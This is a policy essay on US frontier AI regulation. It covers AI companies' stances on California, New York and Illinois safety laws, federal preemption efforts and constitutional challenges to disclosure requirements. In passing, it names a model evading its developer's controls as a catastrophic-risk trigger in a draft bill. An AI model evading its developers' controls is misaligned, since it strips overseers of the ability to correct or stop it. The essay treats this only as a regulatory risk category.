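SB 53 was a milder bill and so easier to support, and Anthropic endorsed it before the legislature's final votes. Anthropic had published its own safety framework since 2023, so the bill mostly required it to continue an existing practice. The endorsement is good evidence that the company did not oppose every binding rule, but weaker evidence that it would accept an expensive one.

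The result was similar in New York. In 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that the RAISE Act's definitions were too broad and that its fines for technical violations could hurt smaller companies. The agreed amendments addressed both complaints, and Anthropic welcomed the law, but only after Governor Hochul had signed it.

In its letter to state senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 but stressed its support for federal regulation. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that only a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over China. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He could not meet OpenAI's objection by amending a state bill, and Congress showed little sign of passing a federal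 one.

In 2025 the company made a more specific request, asking Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 includes a much narrower provision, which lets the state accept equivalent federal standards for incident reports.

By September 2026 OpenAI listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it had supported, although its main objection, the lack of a federal framework, still applied. Lehane conceded that the company had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now backed, and said a recent jump in capabilities had led it to reconsider. This is plausible, since many legislators changed their minds that year for the same reason. But the laws on the list are also much milder than SB 1047, and opposing them after enactment would have achieved little.

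OpenAI endorsed four more California bills in the same statement, after the legislature had passed them but before Newsom had decided whether to sign. That timing makes the endorsements more meaningful. But three of the four place their main duties on safety assessors, AI auditors and companies that make synthetic DNA. Only the bill protecting children who use companion chatbots would directly regulate a product like OpenAI's.

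OpenAI's positions on liability are harder to reconcile. In April 2026 it backed SB 3444, which would provide a safe harbour with conditions. By June it had published a blueprint for federal law that includes liability for severe harms and no blanket safe harbour, meaning no general protection from lawsuits. The two positions may be compatible, since a conditional safe harbour is arguably not a blanket one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a markup of the blueprint, notes that it states liability only as a principle and leaves others to turn it into a workable standard. Of the three motives, avoiding costs best explains why OpenAI supported a specific bill that would limit its liability while endorsing liability only as a general principle.

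Google and Meta are harder to judge. Some of SB 1047's amendments addressed objections from developers of open models, but legislators never added the broad exceptions that the industry wanted. The two companies' opposition therefore doesn't show that they would have rejected a bill that met their objections.

### When the company writes the text

A company that has drafted its own bill is in a weaker position to object to the wording of others. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson said the draft contained proposals the company had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

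Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The numbers match the definition of a catastrophe in California's SB 53, where they help determine which risks a company must assess and report. That requirement is much easier to trigger than the draft's blocking power, which would require officials to prove an imminent danger.

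Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal judge to block a model and prove its case in court. The judge would owe no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves, that the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model, and that the bill would displace the main state laws on frontier AI. He considers the bill much weaker than the July version of the FRONTIER Act, though better on company security, failures of containment and automated AI research.

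The government had cut off foreign users from two of Anthropic's models in June, so the company might reasonably want a judge to check officials who could use safety powers for political ends. Any developer could benefit from such protection. But this reasoning does not explain why the draft would stop the department from setting standards for evaluators, or why the judge would weigh only one side's harms.

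Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to revise its leaked draft bill after critics said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, admitted that the language on overriding state law was "not precise enough". The draft weakens the case that Anthropic's earlier objections were purely about bad wording, because when the company could choose the wording, it chose rules that would be hard to enforce against it.

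OpenAI faces a similar test in 2027. Altman and Brockman say that cautious companies will fall behind unless everyone follows shared rules, and that OpenAI's own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". This is Company A's position. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth and the MONITOR Act's licensing system would both be shared rules, and the licensing system resembles the one Altman recommended in 2023. Both bills would set national rules, so OpenAI's old complaint about state rules would not apply. If it opposes both, it will need to explain which parts it thinks are wrong and what it would accept instead.

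### The merits of the objections

Whatever a company's motive, its objection may be right. Company B could find a real flaw in a bill while looking for an excuse.

The objection about open-weight models is serious. Anyone can download the weights and run or modify the model, so the developer cannot switch off copies or monitor their use. A law that made developers responsible for every copy could end open releases. Lehane argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed, and that they can help cybersecurity defenders. Supporters of regulation can reply that developers should test models more before release because they cannot undo it. Most open models would also fall below the computing thresholds in the state laws. The argument for an exemption is therefore good for ordinary models but weak for the most capable ones, and Lehane expects open models to approach today's frontier.

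Companies also object both to vague duties, such as SB 1047's standard of reasonable care, and to detailed ones. In a letter on SB 1047, Amodei wrote that the young science of testing models was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Each complaint is fair, but together they leave legislators little room, because making a duty more precise also makes it more prescriptive. A statute could instead set a general duty and have an agency fill in the details and update them as testing improves. This would give companies more certainty without fixing today's methods in law. A company that also rejects such an agency has to say who should write the details.

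The complaint about conflicting state rules has more support than the others. Even the RAISE Act's sponsors agree that a federal law would be better. Alex Bores told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists". So far the state laws differ but conflict little. A company that reports ordinary incidents within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. Conflict would become a serious problem if, for example, one state made companies publish details that another required them to keep secret. Lehane now suggests that states adopt common safeguards that Congress can later turn into national law, which he calls "reverse federalism". In a coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups (2026) ask Congress for a strong national minimum that states can exceed. Companies would then face some variation, but no state would have to replace a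 strong law with a weaker federal one.

Competition with China is the hardest objection to assess, because it depends on how much a rule slows American companies down. A ban on releases could delay them by months, while publishing a safety framework would delay them very little. The objection also assumes that speed decides who leads. Lehane disputes this, writing that a technical lead will matter little if people and governments do not trust AI enough to use it. This 2026 statement from OpenAI is a good reply to the letter the company sent in 2024.

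### Trade associations as proxies

A company can let a trade association oppose a bill for it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed SB 53 unless it was amended. After the legislature passed the bill, Meta described it as a step in the right direction despite "areas for improvement". The association may not have had time to reconsider its position after the last amendments, but Meta benefited from the association's opposition during the debate and from its own friendly statement afterwards.

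The same association opposed the RAISE Act, as did the AI Alliance, which represents Meta and IBM among others, and Tech:NYC, whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. Chamber of Progress, one of the groups that asked for a veto, told Governor Hochul that nobody had shown that action on such a scale was urgent.

Business associations can also endorse oversight while opposing a particular bill. In a letter to Newsom about SB 1047, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepted an "important and appropriate role" for government regulation of AI, but asked him to veto the bill, arguing that it was premature and would duplicate federal efforts (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). More than two years later, those efforts have not produced a statute on frontier developers.

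Large associations speak for many companies, and a member that supports a bill may lose the internal argument, so it would be unfair to attribute every position of an association to every member. But a member can easily state its disagreement in public. If a company praises oversight and never mentions disagreeing with its association's attacks on a bill, legislators have good reason to treat the association's position as partly the company's own.

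Individuals create a similar problem. Brockman signed OpenAI's November call for limits on superintelligence, and he helps fund Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed Bores. He can spend his own money as he likes, but legislators are likely to notice both his signature and his funding.

### Safety work as an argument against safety law

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that a company's safety work can help the company avoid regulation. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how file-sharing companies responded to copyright law. A "mechanism of avoidance" makes an existing law less burdensome, for example by making violations harder to detect. A "mechanism of change" influences future law. Wu mainly had lobbying in mind, but Yew and Judge extend the idea to technical practices such as open releases, safety testing and alignment (training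 models to behave as intended).

Yew and Judge's best example is safety testing. Developers publish frameworks containing if-then commitments, which promise certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability, and they present their tests as rigorous enough to show when it has. When legislators propose binding rules, however, the companies call the science of testing "nascent". The natural response is to fund more research, and companies pay for some of it. Better research then makes the voluntary frameworks look more credible, which weakens the case for a law. Yew and Judge compare this with the credit rating agencies, which had a reason to give banks good ratings because the banks paid them.

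In 2021 Google asked the EU to clarify that the AI Act did not cover open-source software, citing its importance to innovation, and the final Act included an exemption with exceptions. The AI Alliance later asked California for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. Since "open source" has no settled meaning in AI, an exemption gives companies a reason to apply the label loosely. Alignment raises a different problem, because when AI systems supervise other AI systems, it is harder to say which person was responsible for a failure.

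Yew and Judge do not claim that these practices are useless or that the companies are insincere. A test can detect a real danger and also serve as an argument against a law. Because almost any safety measure could have both uses, their theory is hard to refute. Their evidence is mostly what companies wrote to governments, which shows how companies used the argument but not whether it changed any law.

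Events after 2024 only partly support the claim that voluntary frameworks prevent regulation. After companies had published their frameworks, California made them a legal requirement, and Illinois then required outside audits of compliance. A company that publishes a promise also gives legislators a text they can make binding. But companies still have influence under these laws, because each developer decides how much risk its framework allows.

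## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Companies that object to conflicting state rules usually ask Congress to override them, which is called preemption. Preemption matters more for frontier AI than for most industries, because the only American statutes aimed at frontier developers are state laws, passed by California, New York and Illinois. If Congress overrode these laws without replacing them, no binding American safety rule written for these companies would remain.

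When Congress overrides state law, it usually supplies a national rule, as it did for food labels in 1990. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, Congress has never really displaced state laws without filling the gap, which slightly overstates the case. A 1998 law stopped states from taxing internet access and created no federal tax instead, though the lack of a tax does not expose anyone to a catastrophe.

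### What the industry asked for in early 2025

The idea of a pause on state AI laws seems to come from Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. It gained support in early 2025, when the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan and several companies asked for preemption in theirs.

Obsolete reports that OpenAI wanted preemption and a "purely voluntary" national framework. Google asked for a unified national framework for frontier models, focused on national security. Meta wanted to override state laws that conflicted with the administration's agenda, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to end state restrictions on model development. Amazon complained about a patchwork of state rules but did not explicitly ask for preemption, and Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention it.

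TechNet, a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. Companies that liked the moratorium would have had little reason to want the standards that would end it.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the ban's main supporters, had said in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing", but the ban came with no federal rules for developers.

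The budget bill was attractive because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate instead of 60 votes. But the Senate's Byrd Rule requires every provision of such a bill to affect the budget. A plain ban on state laws would probably have failed that test, so Senator Ted Cruz's version offered states $500 million in new broadband funding if they stopped enforcing their AI laws. A state that took any of the new money and then broke the condition risked losing its whole share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband programme. To general surprise, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version.

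Tying the ban to broadband money solved the procedural problem but made political support harder to win. The offer was most tempting to rural states with small budgets, many of them Republican. Montana's share of the broadband programme equalled 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% for New York. Republican governors objected, and a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general warned that the ban would cancel laws on deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and phone scams. The watchdog Public Citizen counted more than 200 state laws that the ban would probably override.

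Removing the provision required 51 votes, so if all 47 Democrats voted to remove it, opponents needed four Republicans. Marsha Blackburn, Rand Paul and Josh Hawley had reportedly signed a letter asking for its removal, and two more Republican senators had expressed concerns. The moratorium also faced opposition in the House, where the budget bill had passed by a single vote and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she would oppose the bill if it came back with the moratorium.

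Cruz then offered Blackburn a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But the exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so the ban might still have blocked the laws she cared about. She abandoned the deal and moved to strike the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it early on July 1, 2025.

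The margin exaggerates how many senators disliked the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep it, and even Cruz, a supporter, voted to remove it. Once the provision was certain to lose, its supporters gained nothing by defending it in public. Republican leaders were trying again within months, which fits this reading.

### Later attempts in 2025

The administration's AI Action Plan, published three weeks after the vote, said federal AI funding should not go to states with burdensome AI rules. In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes and therefore attracts unrelated measures. President Trump supported a single federal standard, but in early December the leaders gave up on including preemption in the bill. The version Congress passed covered how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according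 to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself; only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress gave it, can do that. The order therefore relied on less direct ways to pressure states.

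The best-known federal effort was an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court, for example by arguing that they interfere with interstate commerce. The threat of a lawsuit can make legislators cautious, but the department still has to persuade a judge to block a law.

The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, including any that might violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information. That criterion could easily cover frontier AI laws, which consist mostly of disclosure requirements.

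States on the list would lose access to some of the money left over from the $42.5 billion broadband programme after they had paid for new networks. Other agencies were to consider withholding discretionary grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its law while it received the money. The Senate had refused to enact a similar condition five months earlier, which made it easier to argue that the president was imposing what Congress had rejected.

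Two agencies that are normally independent of the White House also received tasks. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Its powers come from communications statutes, so they probably do not cover how a company tests a model. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs. This task concerns rules on bias more than rules on catastrophic risk.

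Finally, the order asked White House advisers to draft preemption legislation for Congress. Their draft had to exempt state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. The order did not extend these exemptions to the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

In March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and stop states from regulating AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children.

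The order did not stop states from passing AI laws. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed a stricter law in 2026. The order had criticised Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law by name, and Colorado did replace it with a milder one. But businesses and the state's governor had wanted changes before Trump signed the order, so its influence there is uncertain.

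### The June 2026 draft

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it would impose federal duties in exchange for a limit on state power. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Obernolte, who had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, accepted mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits, while Trahan, who had favoured stricter oversight, accepted broad preemption. Trahan said the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act.

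*The Great American AI Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states for three years from establishing, keeping in effect or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development would include everything a developer does to a model before deployment, such as training it, testing it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happens after deployment and enforce laws that apply to everyone, and injured people could still sue under common law.

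The draft's requirement for outside audits would also have expired after three years. Developers would have had up to a year to arrange the first audit and then needed one every six months, so each company might have had only four or five before then. The sponsors saw the time limit on preemption as a way to make Congress revisit the subject. If Congress failed to act, states would have regained their powers, but the federal audits would have ended.

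The sponsors' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws but "preempt" others, such as California's rule that developers publish summaries of their training data. Roll Call pointed out that the bill itself makes no such distinction. States would have lost the power to write the rules, but their attorneys general could have chosen to receive the audit reports and enforce the federal rules.

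It is unclear exactly which laws the clause would displace. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", according to Bullock, so courts would have to interpret it. He expects them to consider a law's effects as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court held that California could not use a ban on selling certain pork to regulate slaughterhouses indirectly. By the same logic, a state rule about chatbots on sale might count as regulating development if companies could comply only by retraining the model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) also finds the line between development and deployment hard to draw.

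On Bullock's reading, the draft would displace much more than the three frontier laws. He thinks it would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. The sponsors said that general laws on such material would survive, but the Texas law applies specifically to AI. Some child-safety groups would then oppose the bill, which addresses catastrophic risk and offers them nothing in return.

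He worries even more about the draft's effect on future state laws. Legislators in 2027 or 2028 may want stronger rules because models have become more dangerous, and the draft would stop them from passing any that regulate development. He concludes that the draft contained the best federal framework anyone had proposed but would do more harm than good as written.

### How the FRONTIER Act narrowed the clause

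On July 23 the same two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which took its frontier safety provisions from the larger draft. It limited preemption to risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. States would keep their powers to protect consumers and minors, according to BillTrack50. This answered much of the criticism about child safety, but the bill would still have displaced the main duties in all three frontier laws.

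*Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 post from the Canary Institute, praises the narrower clause but identifies a serious drafting problem. The bill did not make preemption depend on the federal duties, so if a court struck down the federal transparency rules, states would still be unable to enforce their own. The post suggests a one-sentence fix.

Another provision could have had a similar effect. The official who ran the programme could use regulations to raise the size thresholds for coverage, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A company could then fall outside the federal rules while states were still barred from applying theirs, unless the bill limited preemption to companies that the federal rules covered.

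The table sets out what each attempt offered in return for limiting state law.

| Attempt | Limit on states | Federal duties on developers in return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May–July 2025 | No enforcement of most AI laws for ten years, later five | None | Senate removed it 99–1 |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits, loss of grants, possible agency rules | None directly | States continued to pass laws |
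| White House proposal, March 2026 | No regulation of AI development; no "undue burdens" | A "minimally burdensome" standard | Congress has not enacted it |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | No laws specifically regulating model development for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Sponsors replaced its frontier provisions with the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No separate rules on risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | Trahan revised it without the override |

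### How preemption can sink a bill that most members accept

Many companies want preemption more than anything else in a federal law, but it is the concession many legislators are least willing to make. A bill can therefore fail over preemption even if most members accept its requirements for developers.

Suppose that 85 of 100 senators would accept a set of federal safety duties. Of these, 40 will vote for the bill only if it leaves state laws alone, 35 only if it overrides them, and 10 either way. The other 15 oppose the duties altogether. The bill would receive

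without preemption: 40 + 10 = 50 votes
with preemption: 35 + 10 = 45 votes

Both versions fall short of the 60 votes needed to end debate. A sponsor could still succeed with a narrower clause that kept all 45 supporters of preemption and won over 15 of the 40 defenders of state law. The FRONTIER Act was an attempt at such a compromise.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the June draft. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation and co-founded the Public First super PAC network, called its preemption clause a "generational mistake". His group had begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state before she published the text. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but did not accept preemption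 in exchange, saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In July, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the revised bill but still objected to overriding state safeguards.

State laws also give their defenders a bargaining advantage, because the laws remain in force if the talks fail. Every new state law makes a deal more valuable to companies that want one set of rules. This may help explain why supporters of preemption offered no federal duties in 2025 but fairly demanding ones in 2026. The release of Mythos between the two offers is an alternative explanation, and Trahan's account supports it.

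### Why the December bills left stronger state laws alone

All three main bills of December 2026 leave stronger state laws in place. One of them, the revised FRONTIER Act, no longer has its preemption clause or Obernolte's formal sponsorship. This illustrates the trade-off between protecting state laws and keeping the support of lawmakers who favor preemption, although other changes to the bill may also have mattered to him.

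The midterms probably contributed. In July, a Democrat who wanted a vote in the Republican House had to offer Republicans something, and preemption was the obvious choice. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, argued that Congress needed a bill "that can actually pass this Congress and get signed into law", according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). From January, Democrats will control the House schedule and will no longer need to make that concession to get a floor vote.

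The December bills will still need Republican votes in the Senate, so they are better understood as opening positions than as evidence that the push for preemption is over. Anthropic's draft bill from October would also have overridden the main state laws, so even the developer most associated with safety wanted one national rule.

### The case for one national standard

Companies most often complain about the cost of a patchwork of state rules. The best-known estimate of such a cost is for privacy laws. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives industry funding, estimated that if all fifty states had their own privacy laws, complying with other states' laws could cost businesses about $100 billion a year. This projection doesn't transfer well to frontier AI, because privacy laws affect nearly every business that keeps customer data, while the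 frontier laws place most of their duties on a handful of very large companies.

There is also little evidence that state AI laws directly conflict. When Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium for state rules that no company could obey at the same time, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation. Different definitions add legal work, but a company can usually comply by following the strictest one. A Colorado rule that employers keep hiring data appeared to conflict with a Californian right to have data deleted, but California's law already exempts data that another law requires a company to keep.

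A better argument for overriding state laws is that the federal government can regulate more competently. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, so Bullock fears that auditors will compete to be lenient. The June draft would have had a federal agency license auditors and raised that agency's annual budget from its current $15 million to $100 million. Bullock adds that the government needs years to build such expertise and may need it soon.

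This is a strong reason to pass a federal law but a weaker one to override state laws. Congress could fund the agency and license the auditors while leaving the state laws in place. Preemption may be politically necessary to create the agency, but the agency can function without it.

The democratic argument for a national rule is harder to rebut. California's legislature effectively sets rules for models that people use in every state, but a voter in Ohio cannot vote out a California state senator. If a state law delayed a useful model or weakened national security, it would harm people across the country, and Congress is accountable to voters in every state.

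### The case for state experimentation

Defenders of state laws reply that Congress may never act. When opponents of SB 1047 called for a federal law, Senator Scott Wiener pointed out that California had passed a privacy law in 2018 despite similar warnings about a patchwork of state laws, and that six years later Congress still had not passed a national one. He also accused companies of asking for federal rules while making them impossible to pass.

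The federal bills are the best evidence in favor of state experimentation. Bullock found that some of the June draft's transparency provisions copied SB 53 almost word for word. The draft's requirement for outside audits followed a similar one in Illinois. If the moratorium had become law in 2025, Congress would have had much less tested text to borrow.

States have also produced less of a patchwork than critics feared. Just after the Senate vote, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) wrote in *The State of State AI Law* that state bills could either diverge into a compliance patchwork or converge on shared principles. The three states that went on to pass frontier laws adopted the same thresholds and largely the same duties. But three states are a small sample, and all have Democratic governors and legislatures, so laws from Texas or Florida might be quite different.

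State experiments with AI regulation can go wrong, as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination did, but Colorado's legislators were able to replace it. A mistake in a federal law that overrides state laws would be harder to correct, because changing it would need 60 votes in the Senate and no state could try something better in the meantime.

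## Lawsuits against oversight laws and lawsuits by officials

Companies that cannot persuade Congress to override a state law can ask a judge to block it. Officials also sue companies, and when no AI statute covers what a company has done, they rely on consumer-protection and nuisance laws that long predate frontier AI.

Challengers usually start by asking for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a law while the case continues. To get one, they have to show that they are likely to win, so the ruling is a prediction about the final result. It can still matter a great deal because a full case may take years.

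### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as its power to silence them. A law that makes a developer publish a safety framework forces it to speak, so if the law is challenged, a court has to decide how strictly to examine it.

That depends mainly on whether the speech is commercial, which roughly means that it proposes a sale or gives buyers information about one. If it is not, the court will usually apply strict scrutiny. The state must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws survive.

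The leading case for commercial speech is *Zauderer* (1985), which concerned a lawyer's advertisements. The Supreme Court allowed states to require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. When a commercial disclosure does not fit *Zauderer*, judges can apply the intermediate scrutiny test from *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

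A ruling on two California climate disclosure laws is the closest guide to how a court might treat a safety framework. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, issued it on November 9, 2026, after the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged the laws. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wrote one of the two laws, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

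The Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). This requirement covers facts about a company's operations, and it passed intermediate scrutiny. The judges applied strict scrutiny to reports on emissions by suppliers and customers, which concern other people's conduct and often rest on estimates. They also applied it to reports on climate-related financial risk, because a company would have to predict uncertain events and make "value-laden judgments" on a politically contested subject. These last two requirements probably fail strict scrutiny, so the state cannot enforce them for now.

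A safety framework contains material of both kinds. A description of how a company tests its models or protects their weights resembles the emissions reports. An assessment of whether a model could cause a catastrophe is a prediction, and the company's choice of how much risk to accept is a value judgement. A challenger could add that the framework is harder to call commercial speech because it mainly informs the public and the government about dangers to third parties.

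California would have good replies. A developer's framework concerns its own products, while the climate reports covered laws, lawsuits and reputational damage that a company doesn't control. SB 53 also lets each developer choose its own risk thresholds. Preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than informing investors, although the state would still have to show that publication helps prevent them. A court could plausibly uphold the requirement to publish the factual parts of a framework but block the requirement to publish the risk assessments.

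In the climate ruling, the judges held that California could have reduced emissions by regulating them directly, which would have restricted speech less. By the same reasoning, requiring a developer to secure its model weights may be safer under the First Amendment than requiring it to publish its security plans. Governors Newsom and Hochul rejected direct limits on risky releases and signed disclosure laws instead. Legislators who chose disclosure because it was the mildest option therefore have laws that are easier for companies to accept but more exposed to this challenge.

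### xAI's suit over training data

xAI is testing the same doctrine against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train their models. It sued in a federal district court in California on December 29, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Besides compelled speech, xAI argues that the law is too vague and that it takes trade secrets without compensation.

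Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because buyers could use them to compare models, for example by checking whether a developer had used certain medical data in training. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood. He also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage, since the law lists twelve topics a summary must cover.

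The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, nine days after the climate ruling, and had not decided it by November 28. The law remains in force. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals decide what data to collect. California replies that the company has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

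The climate ruling seems to favour California on its training-data law, because a training-data summary describes what a company has already done with its own product. A victory there would be less help in defending SB 53, because Bernal's argument about buyers applies only partly to a safety framework. The people most at risk from a biological weapon may not be customers of the company whose model helped to make it.

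Neither this suit nor xAI's suit in Colorado targets SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. Developers may see little reason to sue over having to publish a document that several of them already published voluntarily, and a company that has endorsed a law would be embarrassed to challenge it. xAI may be the most likely to challenge one of these laws, since it has already sued over two other state AI laws.

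### Interstate commerce, federal law and agency power

A challenger could also argue that the dormant Commerce Clause bars California from regulating AI for the whole country. Courts infer this rule from Congress's constitutional power to regulate trade between states. It forbids states to burden that trade too heavily, even when Congress has not acted.

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although almost all the affected farms were in other states. Effects in other states are not enough by themselves to invalidate a law. A court first asks whether the law discriminates against out-of-state business. If it does not, the challenger normally has to show that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, a test from *Pike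 v. Bruce Church* (1970).

This challenge to a safety framework looks weak because SB 53 treats Californian and other developers alike, and writing a document costs little compared with rebuilding a farm. A state ban on releasing a model would be easier to challenge because companies would find it hard to comply in only one state.

Preemption requires a federal law that displaces state law. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), an immigration case, the Supreme Court set out the main forms. Congress can expressly override state law or regulate a subject so thoroughly that it leaves states no room, and a state law can also be preempted because it conflicts with a federal one. Without a federal statute on frontier developers, a preemption challenge would probably fail today, but that would change if Congress enacted a broad preemption clause.

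Limits on agency power matter less to the state laws than to the federal bills that might follow them. For forty years, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The decision concerns federal agencies, and California's legislature itself wrote the duty to publish a framework, so it is of almost no use in challenging SB 53.

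A new federal regulator would be more exposed to legal challenges. If Congress let the Commerce Department block models that pose an "unreasonable" risk without saying who defines that term, a developer could ask a judge to replace the department's definition with a narrower one. Congress can guard against this by expressly giving the department power to define the term, which *Loper Bright* permits. In the December 2025 executive order, the president asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider overriding state AI laws. *Loper Bright* would also make it harder for the commission to stretch its existing powers to do so.

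The strongest legal challenge to requiring developers to publish a safety framework is therefore that it compels speech. This argument does not depend on a new act of Congress, and the Ninth Circuit has just accepted a version of it against a requirement to report on future risk.

### What happened to Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, required companies that build or use AI for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to guard against discrimination. The law was not aimed at frontier developers, but xAI challenged it in federal court on April 9, 2026, less than three months before it was due to take effect.

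xAI argued that an AI model is itself a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado* adds that the company called the law vague and accused the state of regulating conduct outside its borders. The claim about expression matters most for frontier oversight. If courts accepted it, a rule about how to train a model could become a rule about speech, and legislators could no longer avoid the First Amendment by regulating conduct instead of disclosure.

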